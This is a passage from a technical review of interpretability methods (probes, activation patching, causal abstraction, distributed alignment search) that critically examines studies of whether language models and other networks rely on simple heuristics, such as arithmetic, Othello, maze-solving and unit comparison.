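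Li and colleagues then used activation patching. They took the last token's activations from the prompt that stated the constraint and copied them into the run where the constraint was unstated, at the layer where the probe did best. They measured the change in

log p(correct answer) − log p(shortcut answer)

In Qwen, the patch raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78, which multiplies the odds by nearly 600. On prompts where the constraint didn't apply, the same patch changed the log-odds by only −0.84. In GPT-OSS, the corresponding changes were −0.07 and 0.03, effectively nothing. Unlike the probes, the patch provided evidence that Qwen's activations at that layer can drive its decision. However, those activations carry everything the model has computed by that point, not just the constraint.

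Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS encodes the constraint but doesn't pass it on to the decision. That conclusion is too strong, because the model's written answers change with the constraint. The model was right 76.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 86.8% of the time when it didn't, and the correct answers in the two cases were opposite. The failed patch shows only that replacing one token's activations at one layer had no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might work.

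They also report that the probe's output was only weakly correlated with how strongly each model favoured the correct answer, at 0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS. They take this as a sign that the models make little use of the constraint. But the correlation was weaker in Qwen, where the patch had a large effect, so it doesn't seem to measure use reliably.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

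*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, November 2026) tested whether models respond to irrelevant details in physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer was almost two thirds lower at 80 square metres than at 10.

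The researchers wrote four versions of each of 155 problems and used algebra software to prove that the detail they changed couldn't affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a problem if the probability of the correct answer fell by about 40% or more between the first version and any other. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of the 140 problems in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B to 32.

The largest effects came when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem the correct torque was 6.928 newton metres, and the prompt mentioned a torque of 6.9 in an unrelated system. Qwen answered 6.84, whereas it answered 13.86 or 8 in the other versions. The measured probability of 6.928 fell about 20,000-fold, but Qwen had almost no chance of giving that answer in any version. The size of such a fall can therefore exaggerate its practical importance.

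Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's activations from before it answered, to predict whether it would be sensitive to a problem rather than to detect the cue itself. The probe's AUC was 0.760 at layer 18, the best of 28 layers. A classifier that had only the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and one based on how uncertain Qwen was about its next token scored 0.727. With 135 problems, the probe's lead over the uncertainty classifier could easily be chance. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly did just as well, at 0.766.

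The comparison with shuffled labels is more damaging. The probe scored 0.750 on areas of physics it hadn't trained on, but probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.734, so it had almost no selectivity on this test in Hewitt and Liang's sense. The probe may have learned which kinds of problem tend to be sensitive without detecting what makes them so.

Interventions gave a clearer result. Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, at layer 16 on 20 problems to which Qwen was strongly sensitive. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the fall in probability disappeared, the average effect was 1.87, so the fall typically reversed. Random changes of the same size scored 0.02. One head produced almost all of the effect. Qwen's accuracy on 40 other problems hardly changed, so the intervention hadn't simply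 broken the model.

Patching all the activations at the prompt's last token, where the probe had read them, scored only 0.11, and patching them at the irrelevant detail scored 0.03. Researchers could therefore partly predict the behaviour from the last-token activations, but patching them was a poor way to change it. The head intervention had no reliable effect in Llama or in a third model, so the finding may be specific to Qwen.

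### Why a failed probe does not rule out a cue

A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes. In Ravichander and colleagues' string task, the answer depends on whether two strings start with the same letter. Write "a" as 0 and "b" as 1, and suppose a network stores the two first letters as a pair of activations. The answer is yes for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No weighted sum with a single cut-off gets all four right, so a linear probe fails even though the pair determines the answer. A probe with a hidden layer could succeed, but it might be comparing the letters itself rather than reading the result from the network.

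Word overlap also depends on comparing the words of two sentences. A linear probe could therefore fail at a layer where BERT has encoded the words but not yet compared them, or where it stores the result in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Amnesic probing can likewise leave a property in place, because it stops when linear probes fail, and the rest of the network isn't limited to weighted sums.

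Probe results also depend on the layer and token chosen. The probe for unstated constraints was close to chance at the first layer of GPT-OSS but did better at later layers. In the physics study, the probe for sensitivity scored 0.760 at the last token of the prompt but at most 0.617 at the irrelevant detail.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe to identify which value of the irrelevant detail a prompt contained. It scored 0.532, barely better than guessing. Changing that value changed Qwen's output, so the information must have reached the activations in some form. But the values had little in common across problems (one was a floor area, another a torque), so there may have been no single direction for a linear probe to find.

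## Intervention studies: whether changing the cue inside changes the decision

A probe can detect a cue that the network doesn't use, so researchers also change the activations that seem to carry the cue and check whether the output changes as the heuristic predicts. This test usually gives better evidence than a good fit or an accurate probe that the network uses the cue, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on what they change.

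### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation disables part of a network by setting the chosen activations to zero, replacing them with their averages over many inputs, or replacing them with values from another input (resampling).

Zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with values from other inputs can give conflicting results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had the small language model Qwen3-0.6B choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a near-constant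 signal that the rest of the network relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed anything specific to the question.

Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in the cue. To test whether BERT relies on word overlap, one could pair "The doctor near the actor danced" with "The actor danced", whose words all appear in the first sentence, and then with "The actor slept", which adds a new word. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the method as three runs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The researcher runs the network on each input and saves the activations, then repeats one of the runs with a chosen activation replaced by its value from the other.

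Patching works in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the altered input into the original run to test whether the component is necessary for the original output. Denoising puts an activation from the original input into the altered run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore that output. Noising, like removing a single probe direction, can miss a cue that the network stores twice, because the output doesn't change if the remaining copy is enough to produce it. In that case, denoising one copy still restores the output.

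### What it means for a network to implement a rule

A change in output shows that the patched activations affect the decision, but not that they have the role the rule assigns them. Causal abstraction is a theory of what else is needed to show this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One rule for this task computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), then whether B₁ and B₂ are the same.

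If the input is two circles followed by a square and a star, B₁ is "match" and B₂ is "no match", so the rule's answer is no. Replacing B₂ with its value from an input whose second pair is two triangles makes both values "match", which changes the rule's answer to yes. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold B₂ from the second input's run into the first's. If the network implements the rule, its answer should also change to yes, and swapping B₁ or B₂ between any other inputs should have the effect the rule predicts.

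In general, the condition is

τ(network run with intervention i) = rule run with intervention ω(i)

where τ translates activations into values of the rule's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the rule. The translation can be simple. In a network that Geiger and colleagues present, one neuron computes f(x₁ − x₂) and another f(x₂ − x₁), where f replaces negative numbers with zero. The two activations are equal only if x₁ and x₂ are, so B₁ is "match" when the activations are equal.

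Trained networks rarely give the answer the rule predicts after every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its measure of how faithfully a rule describes a network.

Testing one-cue rules takes extra care because the cue and the answer usually coincide. Copying all of BERT's late activations from a pair with word overlap into one without it would probably change the answer from no to yes, but those activations might encode only the final answer. It would be better to copy from one of the few overlapping pairs to which BERT answered no. Activations that encode the overlap should then push the receiving pair's answer towards yes, while those that encode the final answer should push it towards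 no.

### How distributed alignment search finds what to swap

Swapping a variable requires knowing where the network stores it, and trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons. In a network trained on the matching task, researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the activations was enough to reveal both variables.

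Suppose two neurons store a cue as the sum of their activations and something unrelated as the difference. The original input gives (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Another input gives (0, 2), with a sum of 2. Copying either neuron's activation from the second input into the first would change both the sum and the difference. A rotation that treats the sum and difference as separate coordinates lets us replace only the cue, changing the sum from 4 to 2. The activations become (2, 0), and the difference stays at 2.

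Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from examples. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap, and starts with an arbitrary rotation R. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both lists of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and rotates the result back:

h′ = Rᵀ[m ⊙ Rh₂ + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh₁]

Here h₁ comes from the original input and h₂ from the other input. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry. The network continues running from h′, and the method compares its output with the one the rule predicts for the same swap. The method then adjusts R to reduce the error, leaving the network's weights unchanged. After many steps, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

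### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

The best-known evidence that a language model uses simple rules internally comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied how Meta's language model Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't work through the digits one token at a time.

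They first used patching to find the components involved. Into the run on "226 − 68 =", for example, they copied one component's activation from a run on "21 + 17 =". If r is the original answer (158) and r′ the other one (38), the effect of the patch is

E = ½ [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. The effect is large if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely. A few attention heads mattered because they copied the operands and the operator to the last token. From about halfway through the model, layers of ordinary neurons then produced the answer there.

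To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside it with its average activation over arithmetic prompts. They divided the correct answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by the highest logit of any token, and called the result NL. The circuit's faithfulness is

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where c is the circuit alone, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully averaged model and 1 if it does as well as the whole model. It averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

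Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as the circuit accounting for 96% of the model's performance, but it doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of answers right. NL(M) is 1 because they used only prompts the model answers correctly. If NL(∅) were 0.5, a circuit with an NL of 0.98 would score 0.96, even though an NL below 1 means some wrong token has a higher logit than the answer.

Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. These neurons differed between operations, so the researchers analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately.

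They then looked at which prompts activated each neuron and found recognisable patterns, such as responding when the first operand is even or when the result is in a certain range. The researchers defined a set of heuristic types from these patterns and compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each type should cover. If the overlap was above 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched a heuristic. The threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers chose the types after looking at the neurons, so the result is better evidence that the neurons have describable patterns than that the descriptions are exact.

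For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 activates because the result is between 150 and 180. It raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it can't single out 158 by itself. If another neuron favoured results ending in 8, both would support only 158, 168 and 178, and other neurons could separate those three. Some heuristics depend on a single operand, such as 226 being even, and their neurons often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. According to Nikankin and colleagues, 158 wins because many small contributions add up, which is why they call the mechanism a bag of heuristics.

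They tested this with two kinds of ablation. In one, they zeroed all the neurons of a single heuristic type. On prompts the heuristic covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and for most types it fell less on prompts the heuristic doesn't cover. This comparison helps rule out the problem that Yavuz found with zeroing, since removing a constant signal should affect both groups of prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer and partly because some neurons fail to activate on prompts they should cover.

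In the other test, they zeroed neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics therefore don't seem to have replaced another method of arithmetic, at least after step 23,000.

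The ablations are good evidence that the model uses these cues, but the bag of heuristics is a much less useful predictor than a short rule would be. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on those prompts, so it would be hard to predict individual errors from it.

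The word "heuristic" may also make some of these neurons sound simpler than they are. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 can respond to 226 − 68 only if its input already contains a rough estimate of the answer. Describing when the neuron activates doesn't explain how the model made that estimate.

### Rules inside an Othello network

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board, but more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Linear probes on its activations can identify which squares are empty and which player holds the others. Editing the activations along the probes' directions changes its predictions, so the network evidently uses its representation of the board.

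Researchers proposed in 2024 that OthelloGPT works out the board with many rules, each covering a small area. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one neuron from that work. If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake.

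The 2024 researchers called the bag of heuristics their best guess and said they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm. When they ablated neurons that detect patterns making a move legal, the move's probability fell by only about 1.5% on average in the middle layers. They also worried that the network was far larger than the game required, so it might have room for many special rules where a smaller network would need something more general.

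A later student project tested one version of the idea and found mild evidence against it. The student listed rules for when a move flips a line of pieces and found neurons that seemed to follow many of them. For a given move, the student kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the others' activations with their averages. If the remaining neurons were responsible for flipping the pieces, the network should still have updated the right squares. It did no better than when every neuron's activation was averaged, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched the rules that few were replaced. The test covered only one family of rules, and the student couldn't rule out a programming error.

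Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions kept the network's accuracy high, while removing them or replacing them with their averages lowered it sharply. The trees receive the true state of the board, so they describe what these neurons do with that state but not how the network works it out from the moves.

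The researchers also tested individual patterns. For example, a move to H3 can be legal because of a line of pieces on a diagonal or because of another line. If the trees are right, ablating the neurons for the diagonal should make the network less likely to predict H3 when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when only the other line does. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block.

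| Effect on the move's probability | Neurons' own pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The abstract says the effect was roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the neurons' own pattern, but the average fall was only twice as large. The results were also weaker near the centre. When all 60 squares are included, the figures in the last row become 5.8% and 1.5%. In about two thirds of the positions where the ablated pattern made the move legal, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons do what the trees describe, but that other mechanisms also help predict the moves.

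### Two ways to track a sequence of shuffles

Copies of a network can differ in whether they use a particular cue to solve the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one.

The cue is parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. Adding the parities of all the rearrangements gives the parity of the final order. The cue is easy to compute and always correct, but it only halves the number of possible orders, from six to three with three objects, or from 120 to 60 with five.

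Some models appeared to use an "associative algorithm", which combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combines the pairs into groups of four. The groups double in size at each layer, so about seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. Other models appeared to compute parity in their early layers and then use a similar grouping procedure to choose among the remaining orders. The order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a model learned.

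Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every token up to some point. They measured the effect as

(LD(patched) − LD(altered)) / (LD(original) − LD(altered))

where LD is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference, and 0 means it had no effect.

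Under the associative algorithm, information about the first rearrangement moves towards the end of the sequence, and the distance it covers doubles with each layer. Restoring only the early tokens therefore stops working in later layers. In the parity models, patching in a middle region also restored part of the answer but not its parity, so the model predicted orders with the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that these models compute parity separately from the rest of the answer.

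Other tests supported this result. Probes could read parity from the early layers of the parity models, but only from the last layer of the associative models, or not at all. On sequences longer than those in training, the parity models still got parity right at lengths where they had started getting the order wrong, while the associative models began to fail at both at about the same length. The associative models also usually generalised to longer sequences. Both kinds were almost perfectly accurate on sequences of the training length, so their answers there couldn't have shown which of them used parity.

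Li and colleagues could influence which mechanism a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, but if they were first trained to predict parity alone, they consistently learned the parity mechanism instead. Li and colleagues caution that their tests are necessary but not sufficient for identifying an algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complex.

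### When several explanations pass the same test

Passing an intervention test is weaker evidence for an explanation if other explanations can pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

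They also chose two algorithms for XOR first, then looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined total of 159 different mappings to the network. The median number of mappings rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Less than 2% of the networks in this size comparison had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations.

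Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. With B fixed at 0, A alone reproduces every output, and B does the same with A fixed at 0, so there are two equally small circuits. Testing more kinds of intervention can rule out both. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. The correct explanation includes both components.

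Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in large language models, but they say that anyone who believes this has to show why. There is some evidence that it does occur in them. Yavuz tested three models with one to two billion parameters on questions that take two steps, such as one whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each cause the change.

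The two groups needn't represent different algorithms, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Any group with a large enough total effect could change the answer, much as different sets of heuristics can support the same sum. Some of the effect was disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reply more generally that circuits can look different but compute the same thing. They used an automatic method to find 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those specific to common or rare tokens also worked on tokens of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests weren't simply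 insensitive, since they detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers analyse circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test whether two circuits work on each other's inputs before deciding that they are the same mechanism.

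Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection to interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to find a rule's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that the activations preserve all the information in the input and that some setting of them can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then work out from the activations which answer the rule predicts after a swap, and insert activations that produce it. Because the map itself computes the rule's answer, a successful swap is no evidence that the network uses the rule.

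In practice, the maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for a rule that solves this task.

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only as the model learned the task, which suggests that the maps reflect something the model learned. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled reason to assume that all variables are linear. Some of their linear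 maps also scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may be solving part of the task itself.

Another response is to test the map on a new kind of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. Testing it on new sentences with the same names would not have revealed this failure. Likewise, a map used to support the claim that a network uses word overlap should pass interchange tests on words and sentence structures that were not used to find it.

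The objection about maps is weaker against the arithmetic and state-tracking studies, because neither trained a map to produce the predicted effect. Nikankin and colleagues zeroed individual neurons, and Li and colleagues copied whole activations from one run to another. When the parity models gave orders with the wrong parity after this copying, the parity information could not have come from a learned map. The results could still fit more than one algorithm, but any algorithm proposed for the parity models would have to explain those errors.

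## Studies that examine the choices and the internals of the same network

Researchers usually either fit a rule to a network's outputs or study its internals. Doing both on one network is more informative, because a rule that fits the outputs implies something about the internals, which an intervention can then check. Researchers have done this with a maze-solving network, language models that compare measurements, and a chess-playing network. In each case, though, the tests on outputs and internals addressed slightly different claims.

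### A maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The network receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. The reward was for reaching the cheese, which during training was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so the network could have earned it by heading for the cheese or for that corner.

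These two strategies conflict in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the network doesn't consistently follow either one. Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training area and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, which they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

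They then looked for features of the maze that predicted whether the network would go for the cheese. Of the 11 features they tried one at a time, six did better than always predicting "cheese", and the best was right 77.5% of the time. They settled on a logistic regression with three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

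This rule predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The rule is useful, but it closes only 38% of the gap between that baseline and perfect prediction, since (82.4 − 71.4)/(100 − 71.4) = 0.38. Adding the other three successful features raised accuracy only to 84.1%.

The evidence is stronger for some distances than for others. Without the distance to the corner, accuracy falls to 75.9%. Dropping either of the other two costs less than one percentage point, because their correlation is 0.886 and each can largely replace the other. Mini and colleagues argue that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after controlling for the number of steps, as if the network were drawn to cheese that is visibly close. That would be a flaw in a maze solver, since walls can make the path to a nearby square long.

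However, their tables don't support this claim very well. The weight on that distance is −0.52 in the regression with three features and +0.52 in the one with six, although they describe its sign as stable. Mini and colleagues also fitted the rule to 13 networks whose training had confined the cheese to corner regions of different sizes. The weight was zero or positive in four of them, whereas the other two distances had negative weights in all 13. They also show a pair of mazes with the same two straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese. The network was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer path, which suggests that path length does affect its choice.

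For the internal test, Mini and colleagues looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid out like the picture of the maze. They visually identified 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location, then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

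Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position and that these channels help carry it. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

Mini and colleagues got a weaker result from a second measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Most of those squares aren't decision squares.

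| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. But even for those, the swap had about 70% as much effect when the cheese hadn't moved as when it had.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by editing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one point in the grid of channel 55 to a high value, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking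 the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

None of this tests the distance rule itself. Mini and colleagues counted how often a swap changed the most likely action, but did not check whether the change matched what the three distances predict. In some of their examples, which fit the rule, the network went to the swapped-in position when it was near the top right corner and ignored it when it was far away. Their edits also worked less well for targets farther from the route to the corner, though the network was less likely to reach those squares even without an edit.

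A network needs the cheese's position to compute any of the three distances, but it could also use that position in a different rule, such as heading for the cheese only when the cheese is in the upper right half of the maze. An experiment could test the distance rule by swapping in cheese positions that are equally far from the corner but a different number of steps from the decision square, then comparing the network's choices with the regression's predictions. So far, the three distances predict a fair share of the choices, and the interventions confirm only that the cheese's position is one of the things the network uses.

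### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki and colleagues came closer to testing the same rule in both ways. They asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numerals, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the two units, and the logarithms are base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 to the margin and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

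The two halves of the formula suggest two cues, the larger numeral and the larger unit. Neither is enough by itself. In the example, 110 cm has the larger numeral and 1.2 m has the larger unit.

Qwen3-4B-Base was always right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. Its accuracy fell to about 87% for margins between 0.2 and 0.5 in either direction. For margins within 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most 1.6 times the smaller, its accuracy was between 75% and 79%. Sasaki and colleagues call these pairs boundary examples.

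To find out what predicts the model's preferences, they calculated the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They fitted linear regressions to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The table gives the held-out R² for metric lengths.

| Predictors | All pairs | Boundary examples |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, which gives the correct answer | 0.690 | 0.022 |
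| The size of each quantity in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The numeral difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the simple cues they tried | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The two-sign rule uses only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, or whether the units are the same. It predicts the model's preferences better than the margin does overall, and far better near the boundary. The signs explain 44% of the variance that the margin leaves unexplained over all pairs, and 70% near the boundary (partial R²).

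The value of 0.022 makes the correct rule look worse than it is. Near the boundary, the margin only varies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a linear function of it hardly changes. Even if a model computed the margin perfectly and strongly favoured the right answer, its preference would jump at zero, and a straight line would fit that jump badly.

Sasaki and colleagues addressed this by replacing the regressions with small neural networks that can fit curves and jumps. The margin's R² near the boundary then rose to 0.356, compared with 0.736 for the numeral and unit differences. The most informative comparison is with the sizes of the two quantities in a common unit, because they also determine the margin. Their R² was 0.359. Knowing the two sizes therefore adds almost nothing to knowing the margin, while knowing how the margin divides into numerals and units adds a lot. This is better evidence for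 the two cues than the contrast between 0.022 and 0.763.

Much of the sign rule's fit of 0.763 may come from separating pairs with the same unit, where the model should have a clear preference, from pairs with different units, where the cues conflict. When both quantities have the same unit, the larger numeral is always right. Different metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so if a pair near the boundary has different units, the larger numeral must go with the smaller unit. The signs are therefore the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" as for "130 cm or 1.2 m", although the correct answers are different, so the rule can't follow the correct answer on such pairs. Scoring the two groups separately would show how well the rule predicts the model's choices on pairs with different units.

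The sign rule did about as well near the boundary for imperial lengths (0.710) and metric masses (0.723). Its advantage over the margin also held in all six models for which Sasaki and colleagues report it. But the rule failed when they mixed metric and imperial lengths, scoring 0.703 over all pairs, below the margin's 0.777, and −0.060 near the boundary. A yard and a metre are almost the same length, so knowing which unit is larger gives little indication of how much larger it is. Rules that also accounted for the size of the differences did somewhat better on these pairs, with an R² of 0.303 near the boundary.

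They then used distributed alignment search to look for the two differences inside the model. Each test combines three comparisons. For example, the model might be answering "4 m or 2 km", where the second length is longer. The researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the numeral difference with those from "110 cm or 1.2 m", where that difference is 1.96. They also replace the activations for the unit difference with those from "5 cm or 3 mm", where that difference is 1. The sum is now 2.96, so the model should switch its answer to 4 m. Half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not, so guessing would score 50%.

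Swapping the activations at the end of the second quantity gave the best results. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer after 88% of these swaps at layer 8 and 94% at layer 16. Sasaki and colleagues also searched for other sets of variables and compared them on the same pairs of original and predicted answers. The table gives the average over layers 18, 20 and 22.

| Variables swapped | Predicted answer given |
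|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Size of each quantity in a common unit | 80.8% |
| Numeral difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each numeral and each unit separately | 77.7% |

Two controls scored close to 50%. In one, the researchers exchanged the activations for the two differences, and in the other they used random rotations instead of learned ones. The result therefore depends on finding the right parts of the activations.

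These interventions are good evidence that the model's decision depends on a numeral difference and a unit difference that it represents separately. This explanation leads the alternatives by only about eight points, however, and the model responded to swaps of the two quantities' sizes much more often than chance. The model may also represent those sizes, or the search may have learned to do part of the task itself, as Sutter and colleagues found with some linear maps.

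The interventions don't show that the model reduces the differences to their signs. Sasaki and colleagues predicted each answer from the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that computed and added both differences exactly would make no mistakes and pass this test perfectly. Coarse cues therefore explain the outputs better, but the interventions support only the division into numerals and units.

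The same kind of swap could distinguish the two possibilities. With a unit difference of −2, changing the numeral difference from 1.5 to 2.5 reverses the correct answer but keeps both signs the same. If the model used only the signs, its answer shouldn't change.

Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods rank explanations but can't identify the model's algorithm, and that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model. Their results cover answers given without written reasoning. When they tried a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing first, it often converted the units explicitly. For example, it turned 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before correctly choosing 46.431 mm.
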